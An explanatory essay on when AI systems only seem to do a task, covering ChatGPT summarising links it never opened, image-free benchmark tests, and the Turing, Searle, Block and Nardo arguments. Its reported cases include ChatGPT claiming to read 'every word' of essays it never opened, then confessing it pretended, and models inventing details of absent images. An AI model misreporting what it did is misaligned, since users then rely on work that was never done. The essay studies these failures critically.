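# Seeming to do a task and doing it: when the difference matters in AI systems

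## What it means for an AI system to seem to do a task

AI systems now produce many kinds of work, including summaries, translations, chess moves and computer programs. People who distrust that work often object that the system only seems to do the task. This objection depends on the difference between resemblance and reliable competence. Output resembles competent work when it shares the visible features of such work, whether or not it is correct. A system is reliably competent when it can do a task correctly across the whole range of cases the task covers, including unusual ones. A user who sees a single output can see the resemblance directly but has to infer the competence.

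The gap is plainest where a system summarises a text that it never had.

### Summaries of unread pages

In March 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT could not open web pages, but when people pasted in addresses and asked for summaries, it produced them. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, tried four made-up addresses styled as news stories about the singer Taylor Swift, none of which led to a page. ChatGPT refused to summarize those in which Swift was secretly a panda or had discovered a new breed of panda, on the ground that the story was fictitious. It also refused one about Swift arguing for science education, dated March 2023, because the date was supposedly in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT returned a full summary that included a tweet, a science teachers' conference and some background on Swift's earlier statements.

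ChatGPT was working only from the words in the web address. Its refusals made the deception more convincing because they looked like the behaviour of a system that checks its sources. Willison admits that they briefly made him doubt his own conclusion, and that he nearly fell for the trick despite having used ChatGPT since its launch.

*Collections* (2023), an essay from the month before, describes ChatGPT's training as if the model had gone through every book in a library once, distilled the statistical relationships between the words, and then "burned the library". ChatGPT could not go back to its sources, and no source for the Swift story had ever existed.

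OpenAI added a browsing mode within weeks, with a visible notice whenever ChatGPT had opened a page, but the problem continued. In May 2024 Nilay Patel, an editor at the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and received an invented summary. Willison (2024), in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, attributes this to The Verge blocking ChatGPT's browser from its site. The answer gave no sign that ChatGPT had failed to open the page.

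A year later, Guinzburg (2025), in *Diabolus Ex Machina*, published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to link in a letter to an agent. ChatGPT recommended several and gave reasons. Clegg (2025), in *AIer, AIer, pants on fire*, retells what came next. Guinzburg asked whether it was really reading the essays, and ChatGPT replied, "I am actually reading them - every word." She pointed out that it had given quotations that did not appear in her piece. ChatGPT apologized, gave another completely wrong answer, and then replied, "I didn't read the piece and I pretended I had."

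Clegg notes that he cannot verify this account. The confession is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that can produce "every word" without opening a page can also invent an admission of guilt. The false quotations are stronger evidence, since anyone can compare them with the essays. Marcus, in *LLMs*, a critical commentary from June 2025, thinks the model probably never read the links, and adds that other models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, could open links at least to some degree.

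### What assistants do with links now

All the major assistants can now search the web, and many can open a link. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation for developers using its Claude models, describes the steps as of the Claude 4.6 generation. The model first requests the page. Anthropic's servers then retrieve the text and add it to the model's input, and the model writes its answer. If the retrieval fails, the model receives an error code instead. If the page is longer than a limit the developer has set, the tool cuts it off. A summary may therefore be based on the whole page or only on its opening part. If the model never requests the page, the summary is based on the address alone, as in 2023.

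Assistants that can search the web do not always do so when they need to. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about the event, and ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack and got a correct answer drawn from a web search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that the error came from the automated routing that determines when ChatGPT searches. The comparison is loose because the two queries came at different times, but OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between.

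Google's equivalent tool for its Gemini models keeps a separate record of which addresses opened. *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted* reports a March 2026 test that compared this record with Gemini's own description of what it had retrieved. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then an older model. Ordinary web pages opened on every run, even twenty at a time. A valid public PDF failed on all three runs, although Google lists PDFs as supported. For the same page, Gemini's estimates of the length ranged from 10,950 to 17,476 characters, while the software's count of the retrieved text varied by less than 1%. A retrieval log is much better evidence that a system had the page than anything the system writes about its own reading. Whether an ordinary user can see the log depends on the application.

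### How a language model and a chess engine produce an output

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. A language model is a system that developers train to continue text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It works in units called tokens. *AI Slop is Invading the Chess World*, a chess player's blog post, estimates that a token averages about three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, the developers' software adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a very large body of text. Lowering this sum means giving higher probability overall to the tokens that actually came next.

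This loop has no step that retrieves an essay, so an essay can affect the summary only if a person or tool has put its text in the model's input or the model was trained on it. Otherwise, the loop still runs and produces what a summary of such an essay would probably look like.

Current models get much more training after this first stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outcomes, which teaches the models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

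Knowing that a system was trained to predict the next word is not enough to tell whether it does a task or only seems to. Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that dismissing such a system as "really" just predicting the next word confuses the process that shaped it with what it does inside. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people still do arithmetic. His best evidence is a study in which Anthropic researchers looked at how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents the relevant character counts as positions on a spiral curve in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curve. Prediction training therefore produced a method of measuring length, though this one finding does not show that models have a sound method for every task.

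A chess engine, a program built only to play chess, works differently. Massaro, in *LLMs Can't Teach You Shit*, explains the principle with a much smaller game. In that game, the program follows every line of play to its end, scores each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, and then works backwards, assuming that both sides always choose their best option. The value of a position p to the player whose turn it is, V(p), is the largest value of −V(p′) among the positions p′ that one move can reach. The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

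Chess has too many possible positions for a program to search them all. Each side has 20 possible first moves, which already makes 400 positions after one move each, and later turns can offer several dozen choices. Engines therefore stop the search at some depth and estimate how good the position is, which the strongest modern engines do with a trained neural network. The engine then plays the best-scoring move from a list of legal ones. A language model asked for a move writes it as text, one token after another, and may well arrive at the same move as the engine.

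### Four complaints in one phrase

"It only seems to" can express at least four complaints, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

In the simplest case, the system never performed the operation. The standard example is a system that responds as if it had read a link it never opened, and models that accept images can do something similar. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images in 20 categories, without supplying the images. The models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. They invented details such as car number plates and diagnoses of skin cancer. Newer models have since replaced these, but newer models don't always do better on this point, and Asadi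 and colleagues saw the rate rise between versions of the same model.

A different complaint is that the system performed another operation, one that often gives the same output. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a model that must fill in what happens next to a patient with a cough. It can write "fever" because the words "cough" and "fever" tend to occur together, or because it has built up a theory of the disease. The answer is the same in both cases. The charge that ChatGPT shortens texts instead of summarising them is a complaint of this type.

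The complaint matters a great deal for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to score and compare AI systems. A benchmark score counts right answers regardless of how the system reached them. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks of visual understanding, with and without the images. On average, the models' accuracy without the images was 70–80% of their accuracy with them. This ratio slightly overstates how well the models did without the images, because it does not subtract the correct answers expected by chance, which is 25% on questions with four options.

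In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model in the comparison and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers go together. The radiologists had no such practice with the question set, so we can learn little about radiology from the result. But it does show that a model can get a top score on this benchmark without ever having seen an X-ray.

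Or the complaint may be that the system really performs the operation, but only on familiar cases. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces an exchange in which a user named Abhijit offers a chatbot a supposedly new game, "NB-inverted chess". The knights and bishops swap starting squares, and each piece moves as the other does in ordinary chess. The two changes cancel out, so the game is ordinary chess with two names swapped. The chatbot missed this, though someone who knows chess would see it after a moment's thought, however odd the wording. A single exchange is weak evidence, and chatbots tend to go along with whatever a user proposes, which might explain the miss just as well. To establish the complaint, a tester would have to compare the system's performance on many familiar cases with its performance on matched cases unlike those in its training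 or earlier testing.

Finally, someone may accept that the system performed the right operation and that the operation holds up on unusual cases, but still object that the system understands and feels nothing. A chess engine, for example, takes no pleasure in finding a forced win. The blog post on inverted chess also raises this objection to the chatbot's cheerful offer to explore the game, and Marcus raises it when he writes that language models do not really lie, because they have no real intentions. The mathematician Alan Turing and the philosopher John Searle disagree about whether a good enough imitation could lack understanding. A lack of understanding or feeling reduces the value of the work only in some cases. It does not matter to an engineer who needs a sum from a calculator, but a letter of condolence may lose most of its purpose if its writer feels nothing.

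### Three kinds of task

Which of these complaints matters depends on the task. It is useful to divide tasks roughly into three kinds, though this division is only for convenience and is not an established one in the literature.

A product task is fully achieved once a correct output exists. Adding two numbers is one.

A model does a source-bound task only if its output depends on a particular source, such as the essay it was asked to summarise or the X-ray it was asked to describe. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, writes M(x, q) for a model's response to an image x and a question q, and M(∅, q) for its response to the question alone. If the two responses match, there is reason to suspect that the model did not use the image. *Mirage Probes* rightly treats the match as only a proxy, since a model can examine an image and arrive at the answer it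 would have guessed anyway. The same comparison works for texts, where one can also swap the source. If a summary stays the same when someone substitutes a different essay, the model has not summarised either essay.

Part of the point of a performance task is who does it or how, as when a pupil practises an instrument. *The text is not the product*, an essay on university teaching, mentions a dean who suggested that students could have AI summarise 500 pages. The essay asks why an employer would want graduates who had read the summary instead of working through the pages, an objection that applies even if the summary is flawless.

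The same piece of work can be a different kind of task depending on its purpose. A summary that a manager orders before a meeting is source-bound, and the same summary assigned as homework is also a performance task. A chess move is a product when an analyst wants to know the best continuation, and part of a performance when two people are playing each other. The complaint that "the operation never took place" can therefore be decisive in one setting and irrelevant in another. Guinzburg needed advice based on her essays, which ChatGPT could not give because it had not opened them. A calculator that looks up 7 × 8 in a stored table still gives the correct answer, 56, without multiplying.

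## When an imitation of a task is the task itself

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since 1950 about when imitating a task, as a calculator does when it looks up an answer, counts as doing it. They mostly discussed thinking and understanding, but their arguments also apply to arithmetic and summarizing, where they are often easier to judge.

### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) starts with the question "Can machines think?" but replaces it with a party game, because answering it from the ordinary use of the words would take an opinion poll, which he calls absurd. In the game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether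 the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game because he considered "think" too vague a word to argue about. He also held that typed questions can cover almost any field of human activity, so the game tests intellectual ability broadly while leaving out looks and voice. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Researchers still disagree about whether language models have passed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks the question is badly put because there are many Turing-like tests with different judges and rules.

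One can accept that "think" is vague and still deny that conversation is a good test of it. Turing considers the objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and so fail the game. He calls this objection very strong, but answers that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Passing is therefore meant to be sufficient for success, but not necessary. His later critics pressed the opposite objection, that a machine might pass without thinking.

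Turing's sample questions also show that imitating a person at a task can differ from doing the task. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, his imagined witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect sums would give it away. The witness's wrong answer is a good imitation of a person adding. But when asked a chess question, the witness gives a real checkmate. To imitate a player who finds the mate, it has to give the mating move. In these examples, an imitation achieves the task if the person imitated gets it right.

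### The Chinese room and the storm

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that giving good answers does not prove understanding. His example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A human reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never says whether he did. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer, and some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

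Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, going only by the symbols' shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back "answers". In time the rules become so good, and Searle so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, even though he still understands no Chinese.

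Searle's Chinese room argument has two premises. A person who runs the program by hand does not understand Chinese, and the program gives a computer nothing that it doesn't also give the person. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Critics of the Chinese room argument usually reject its assumption that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing in the room does. According to what Searle calls the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. This answer assumes that a man understands whatever any process inside him understands, which defenders of the reply deny. Searle also points out that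 the part of the man that knows English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. That difference is real, but the two sides disagree about whether a richer program could close it. Searle accuses his opponents of begging the question, but his own argument does so nearly as much.

Searle grants at the start of his thought experiment that the Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, so someone outside who only wants the questions answered gets what they need. He doesn't object in this paper to using computers as tools, but he denies that the tool has a mind.

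Searle also remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and asks why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. The comparison works only if understanding, like rain, depends on the physical powers of whatever produces it and not just on a pattern that a program can copy. Searle thinks it does, and that brains have the required powers. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends a related view that ties consciousness to our nature as living organisms.

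A common reply is that a simulated calculation is a calculation. If a program correctly simulates an adding machine, gear by gear, the number it produces is the sum. The technical basis is in Turing's paper, where he explains that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states. We therefore don't need to build a new machine for each computing job, because a computer that mimics another machine also does that machine's job.

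Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Adrian de Wynter built and trained a simple neural network inside the video game Age of Empires II. De Wynter argues that some properties of such a network, including its responses to prompts, can stay the same in any sufficiently powerful medium, even Lego, but that people may interpret its behaviour differently depending on the medium. De Wynter therefore concludes that claims that a system has human-like attributes need explicit measurement criteria.

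The reply about calculation assumes that the result of the task consists of information. Simulated rain doesn't wet the ground, but simulated gears produce the same sum as real ones. The reply therefore refutes the general rule that a simulation is never the thing simulated. Chess moves and computer programs are clearly like sums in this respect, but the reply leaves open whether understanding is like sums or like rain.

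The simulation also has to copy how the machine works, not just how it looks. An animated film of an adding machine can show keys going down and digits turning, but it cannot work out a sum that the animator did not draw.

### Block's table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Programmers first write out every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because people can type only so many characters in an hour. When the interrogator types an opening remark, the machine looks for a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line from it. After the interrogator's second remark, it looks for one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up.

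Block's machine looks up its replies in a table and answers sensibly whatever the interrogator asks. Block nevertheless says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence on show belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. His example is harder to dismiss than a machine with a few memorised answers, because the table covers every question the interrogator could ask in an hour-long conversation, so no line of questioning would expose the machine.

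One could argue that looking up a reply can be intelligent if the table is good enough, though few people find that view attractive. The more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that the machine only needs to be possible in principle to refute a definition of intelligence based on behaviour alone.

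That answer counts against the definition but does much less to weaken behaviour as evidence. A machine small enough to exist has to produce most of its replies by some method more compact than a full list. By Turing's figures, the Manchester computer could be in about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ different states, and no one could write out a table of what it does in each, yet it stored only about 165,000 binary digits. If a real system gives good answers to many questions that its makers could not have foreseen, a stored list is a poor explanation. The system may still be using a shortcut that fails elsewhere, as the text-only model did when it answered questions about X-rays it had never seen.

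For a person who wants sums, a complete table is as good as an adding circuit, but it is impractically large. A table for every pair of numbers of up to ten digits needs 10²⁰ entries. A table becomes a problem for the user when it has gaps and the user cannot tell where they are.

### Nardo's criterion

Cleo Nardo's *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* is about complaints in which X is something impressive, such as writing poetry or planning, and Y is something dull, such as predicting tokens or multiplying matrices. Nardo, who writes about AI alignment, offers a general criterion that if two tasks reduce to one another, it is meaningless to ask whether a machine is "really doing" one or the other.

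The essay gives two sets of definitions. In the first, a task is a way of processing information, an algorithm achieves the task if it processes information in that way, and resources are abstract quantities such as steps and memory. In the second, a task is a way of changing the state of the world, a machine achieves the task by making that change, and resources are physical ones such as energy, hardware and money. Nardo prefers the second set because he considers it more general and closer to what people care about.

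Task X reduces to task Y if, for every machine A that solves Y, some machine B can solve X by interacting with A, without the two together using many more resources than A uses to solve Y. The criterion applies when each task reduces to the other.

The definition rests on a view of what "doing" means. Nardo explains that when people say a calculator adds numbers, they mean that someone could use it to add numbers. Similarly, Google Maps only lights up pixels, but it "finds" the shortest way to the pub in the sense that a person can use those pixels to get there by the shortest route. The physical state of a phone does not determine whether a string of ones and zeros stands for a number, a word or a date. Saying that the phone multiplies matrices therefore already goes beyond the physics, and Nardo sees no good reason to accept that description but reject higher-level ones, such as finding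 a route.

A commenter on the essay came upon a loophole in the definition while discussing the poet Rilke. Suppose X is copying a page of poetry and Y is writing one. Someone can copy a page while Rilke writes a different one, and together they use few more resources than Rilke would alone. Under the definition, copying then reduces to writing, although Rilke contributed nothing to the copy. Any two tasks that need similar resources reduce to each other in the same way, since B can ignore A and do the whole job. Nardo evidently intends A to do the work, so the definition should also require that B use few resources compared with what X would need without A's help.

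With that repair, the criterion covers fewer cases than Nardo suggests. The essay treats sentences such as "it isn't learning that dogs have fur, it's just predicting pixels" as indefensible, and in the comments Nardo says there is no sense in which a computer multiplies matrices without recognising dogs. But the general tasks of recognising dogs and multiplying matrices do not reduce to one another. A machine that multiplies any two matrices is little help in recognising dogs until someone supplies the weights of a trained network, which is the hard part. Nor will a dog recogniser multiply two matrices of the user's choosing. "It's just multiplying matrices" is wrong for a simpler reason, which is that this particular machine recognises dogs by multiplying matrices and so is doing both.

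The same reply applies to the objection that a model is doing "mere pattern matching". Harnad, in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, reproduces the abstract of a February 2026 talk by the psychologist Gary Lupyan, who replaced most or all of the content words in texts with nonsense. Language models could often make sense of the results. For instance, they turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Lupyan argues that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. His demonstration shows that calling a method "pattern matching" does not establish that the resulting ability is narrow, though it does not show how far any given ability extends.

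### A worked example from chess

The criterion is clearest in chess. Let X be the task of playing perfectly, which means choosing, in any position p, a move that secures the best result the player can force. If V(p) is the value of position p, as before, a perfect move leads to a position p′ where −V(p′) = V(p). Let Y be the task of predicting what a perfect player will do.

Someone with a machine that predicts a perfect chess player's moves can use it to play perfectly, by giving it the position and playing whatever move it predicts. A machine that plays perfectly can likewise be used to predict a perfect player, by taking the move it plays as the prediction. Either use requires only copying down a move, so whether the first machine is playing chess or "only predicting a perfect player" can make no difference on the board.

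A position often has several perfect moves, so playing perfectly and predicting a perfect player's move are exactly the same task only if any perfect move counts as a correct prediction. To predict which one a particular perfect player will choose, someone with a machine that plays perfectly would have to know how that player decides between equally good moves. They would also have to find all the perfect moves, perhaps by trying each legal move and letting the machine play both sides to the end. With a few dozen legal moves and games of about a hundred moves, this takes thousands of calls to the machine. Whether that still counts as little extra work depends on how much computation each call takes.

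Now let Z be the task of predicting the moves in ordinary game records, including the players' mistakes. Suppose that in one position, 60 of every 100 recorded players take a pawn and lose by force, while 10 find the only winning move. A model gets its best prediction score by giving the pawn capture a probability of 60% and the winning move 10%. Someone who always plays the model's most likely move will therefore take the pawn and lose. Improving the predictions does not help, since 60% is already correct.

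Playing chess perfectly is also not enough to predict how people play. A perfect player can identify the winning move, but not which mistake most people will make or how often they will make it. Neither ability includes the other, so in this case it makes sense to say that a machine is predicting chess games and not playing chess well.

The difference between predicting a chess player's next move and choosing a good one depends on the game records and the position. Most recorded players will recapture a queen, so in such positions the predicted move is also a good one. If the record shows that both players are grandmasters, the most likely moves will be much better than in a game between weaker players. A developer can also reward the model for winning, so that training no longer rewards prediction alone. How well such models play has to be measured.

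### Objections to the criterion

A commenter on Nardo's essay objects that two tasks rarely reduce exactly to each other. When they reduce only partly, the commenter adds, the two descriptions of what a machine is doing agree in ordinary cases but give different predictions in unfamiliar ones. So someone who needs to know what the machine will do when the stakes are high, or when the input is unlike any before, has a practical reason to ask which description is correct.

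Nardo replies that every such description has limits. A desktop computer cannot multiply matrices inside the sun's corona or add numbers with 10²⁰⁰ digits. People say it multiplies matrices because it does so under normal conditions, and they could say "this desktop writes music" with similar disclaimers.

But the cases people argue about lie between the normal and the absurd. One example, from the discussion under the essay, is Godot, software for making video games. It reproduces the usual look of a lit scene with shortcuts that do not correspond to how light behaves. This is fine for most games, but it would mislead a designer who wants to know how a room full of mirrors and coloured glass would really look. That designer needs software that follows the physics.

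Nardo concedes much of this objection. In reply to another comment, Nardo agrees that "the machine does X" is more true when the machine does X with greater probability, in a wider range of environments, with fewer side effects, and despite attempts to trick it. That comment compared a program that supposedly detected tanks by the brightness of the photograph (a story that may be apocryphal), an image classifier that would label a sheet of paper as a dog if someone wrote "dog" on it, and GPT-4, which could describe a picture of a dog in great detail. All three can give the right answer on an ordinary picture, but they differ greatly in how far one can trust them on the next picture. On this view, "really doing it" is a matter of degree and is close to reliable competence.

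A different objection is that, for some tasks, people count an inner state as part of the task. It is easy to write a program that prints a scream of pain when someone presses a button. A scream is good evidence of pain in a person, but hardly anyone would say that the program is in pain. Nardo's definition of a task as a change in the world covers the printed scream, but it covers the pain only if the machine's feelings count as part of the state of the world. The disagreement is then about whether the machine has any feelings.

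Poetry is less clear-cut. One commenter argues that a person writing a poem is making sense of their own inner life as well as filling a page. Another thinks that readers enjoy a poem partly by guessing at the poet's state of mind, and that people value an original painting over a nearly perfect copy for a similar reason. Nardo suspects that reverence plays a part, and notes that people have been far more incredulous about machines writing music than about machines writing JavaScript. Reverence may explain some of that difference, but it's also true that listeners often care who wrote a song, while hardly anyone cares who wrote the code behind a web form.

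### Applying it to the three kinds of task

For product tasks, the criterion works as Nardo intends. If a machine returns the right sum whenever someone needs one, the objection that it is "only manipulating symbols" does not make the sum any less correct. The user still has to ask whether the machine's range covers all the sums they need.

The same holds for tasks that depend on a source, such as summarising an essay, as long as the task covers every possible source. A system that guesses an essay's content from its web address cannot adjust its summary when the essay changes, so guessing is no substitute for summarising, however convincing a single guess may look. If a guess happens to match the essay, the user has an accurate text but no more reason to trust the next guess.

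The point of some performance tasks is to change the person who does them. A pupil who practises the piano gets better at playing, but a loudspeaker playing the same notes leaves the pupil's skill unchanged. Nardo's physical definition can capture this difference because the pupil's skill is part of the world, so it sensibly implies that the loudspeaker has not done the practising. The point of other performance tasks depends on how the result came about. Two letters of condolence may have the same words and comfort the reader equally, even though only one comes from someone who knew the dead man. The letters are equal under the criterion if the task is defined by its end state, but the criterion does not determine whether the task should be defined that way.

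### Rapaport and Chiang in 2026

Rapaport has recently defended judging systems by their behaviour. He argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent, and that they can only respond to its output. People judge one another's intelligence in the same way, without inspecting neurons. He compares a Turing test to a cooking competition, where the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as the dish. In his view, dull statistical work inside a system is sufficient if its output meets every criterion a demanding judge can set.

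Much depends on how demanding the test is. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A credulous judge who chats with the system, or accepts the AI-written answer at the top of a search page, has in effect already passed it, whereas an incredulous judge is an expert who looks for missing abilities. Turing noticed that the imitation game without its human competitor resembles an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport says that language models have satisfied the general public, but that expert judges have not generally accepted them as intelligent.

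Rapaport says he is not a behaviourist, and he does not think people should trust what they have judged to be intelligent. Fluent language may be true, false or fiction, and the wording usually doesn't show which. He also doubts whether a system's account of its own reasons can be trusted. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about the mathematician Vera T. Sós, and it replied that Vera is a woman's name. This may describe how the model arrived at the pronouns, or it may be a plausible story made up afterwards. Rapaport's position is therefore about when people will call a system intelligent, and it gives them no reason to accept a summary without checking it.

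The novelist Ted Chiang takes the opposite side on consciousness. In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (The Atlantic, June 2026), he asks what a video would have to show to convince him that an astronaut was orbiting Alpha Centauri, more than four light-years away. He says nothing in the video could, because he would first need good evidence that astronauts had reached Mars, the moons of Jupiter and the orbit of Pluto. Faking the video is far easier than building the spaceship, and Chiang thinks producing "a plausible simulacrum of a conversation" is likewise far easier than producing a conscious program that wants to talk. He therefore proposes treating text as a medium for deepfakes. Before he took a conscious, language-using machine seriously, he would want to see earlier steps, such as a program with a real or virtual body that survives as well as a lizard, and later one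 that copes with new situations as well as a mouse.

Chiang's other argument compares chatbots to characters in fiction. A language model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, and no one concludes that it has brought either man back to life. It can also write both sides of a conversation between a user and a helpful chatbot. Chiang argues that if a real person types the user's lines instead, the chatbot is still a fictional character, like the Caesar in the first conversation.

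Several replies to Ted Chiang accept his conclusion, or something close to it, but reject his arguments. *Somewhat Contra Ted Chiang on AI Consciousness* objects that he confuses the characters with their author. If Chiang wrote the Caesar dialogue himself, his Caesar would not be conscious, but that would prove nothing about Chiang. Shevlin (2026), in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, thinks it unlikely that current models are conscious, but he denies that calling them sentence-continuation machines settles the question. A baby is a collection of proteins, but also an organism and somebody's child, and one description doesn't rule out the others. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* adds that one could describe a brain in equally deflating terms.

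These replies do not address the Alpha Centauri argument, which concerns how much an observation can prove. That argument is sound wherever an appearance is much easier to produce than the real thing, which is why a confident summary is poor evidence that a chatbot opened the page. It does not apply where a perfect imitation would be the real thing. If a move looks like checkmate to someone who has checked every escape square, it is checkmate. Similarly, the new mathematical proofs that Shevlin mentions are real proofs once a reliable checker has accepted every step.

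Chiang draws a similar line. He says that language models' lack of subjective experience matters little to whether they are useful tools. He thinks moral reasoning requires a history of feeling and of living with one's decisions, and he separates it from the reasoning needed to write code. His example is a person grieving for a dog. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, suggested that Claude might properly reply that it has no personal experiences "but I do understand". Chiang prefers the search engine, which led him to a forum where people who had lost their own dogs described what it was like. He is right that the chatbot's reply cannot give a mourner the company of someone who has been through it, but a correct answer is enough if the mourner wants to know how to dispose of the dog's leftover medicine safely.

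## Whether a correct result is worth more when it comes from ability

Someone who needs one correct answer can use it whatever produced it. It is less clear whether the answer is worth more if it came from knowledge or skill rather than luck. Philosophers usually ask this about beliefs, namely whether knowing something is better than merely being right about it, and if so, why. This question in epistemology, the study of knowledge, goes back to Plato.

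### Plato's guide to Larissa

The original example is in Plato's dialogue *Meno* (available in English translation on Perseus). Socrates imagines a man who knows the way to the city of Larissa and leads others there. Another man has never been there and does not know the way, but his opinion about it happens to be correct. Socrates says the second man is just as good a guide. Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always find the right road, while a man with a right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone who always has the right opinion will always be right, and Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more.

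Meno was thinking of many journeys, including some on which an opinion might turn out wrong, while Socrates was thinking only of those on which it is right. Much of the later disagreement also comes from whether people consider all the cases or only the ones with a correct result.

Plato's answer uses the statues of Daedalus, which in legend would run away unless tied up. A true opinion does all the good one could ask while it stays, but it tends to slip out of the mind until its owner ties it down by working out why it is true, which turns it into knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road to Larissa that at first seems to go in the wrong direction. A traveller with only a correct opinion may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the way is more likely to keep going.

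This is a good reason to prefer knowledge on a long journey, but it does not apply to a guide who only has to point to the right road once. Stubbornness can also keep a belief in place, so a stubborn man with a lucky hunch will also walk on to Larissa. Even after telling Meno about the statues, Socrates holds that right opinion is no worse than knowledge as a guide to action. He adds one limitation, suggesting that Themistocles and other Athenian statesmen governed by good opinion and therefore could not make other people like themselves.

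### The swamping problem

The modern version of Plato's question began as an objection to reliabilism. In its simplest form, this is the theory that a person knows something if their belief is true and came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight at close range. Most reliabilists add a further condition to exclude certain lucky cases, but the objection is easiest to see without it. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set it out in three steps:

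1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process has produced.
2. If a belief is true, its value does not rise because a reliable process produced it.
3. Therefore, knowledge is worth no more than a true belief that an unreliable process produced.

Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Most people find the conclusion hard to accept and usually respond by giving up the reliabilist definition in the first step.

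The best-known defence of the second step is Zagzebski's espresso example in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*. People value a reliable espresso machine because they value good espresso. Nobody values a tap for dripping reliably, because nobody wants the drips. But a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine, and a beautiful garden is no less beautiful if an unreliable gardener planted it.

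*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson, 2009) quotes a similar example from Jonathan Kvanvig, another critic of reliabilism. A shopper who wants chocolate has an accurate list of the shops that sell it. A list of shops that both sell chocolate and are likely to sell it would be no more useful.

Treating a correct result as worth more because it came from ability would count the same value twice. Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which two equally good apples hang on a tree and one can be reached only with a ladder. The ladder is useful for getting the higher apple, but it would be a mistake to add the ladder's usefulness to that apple's value and conclude that the higher apple is better.

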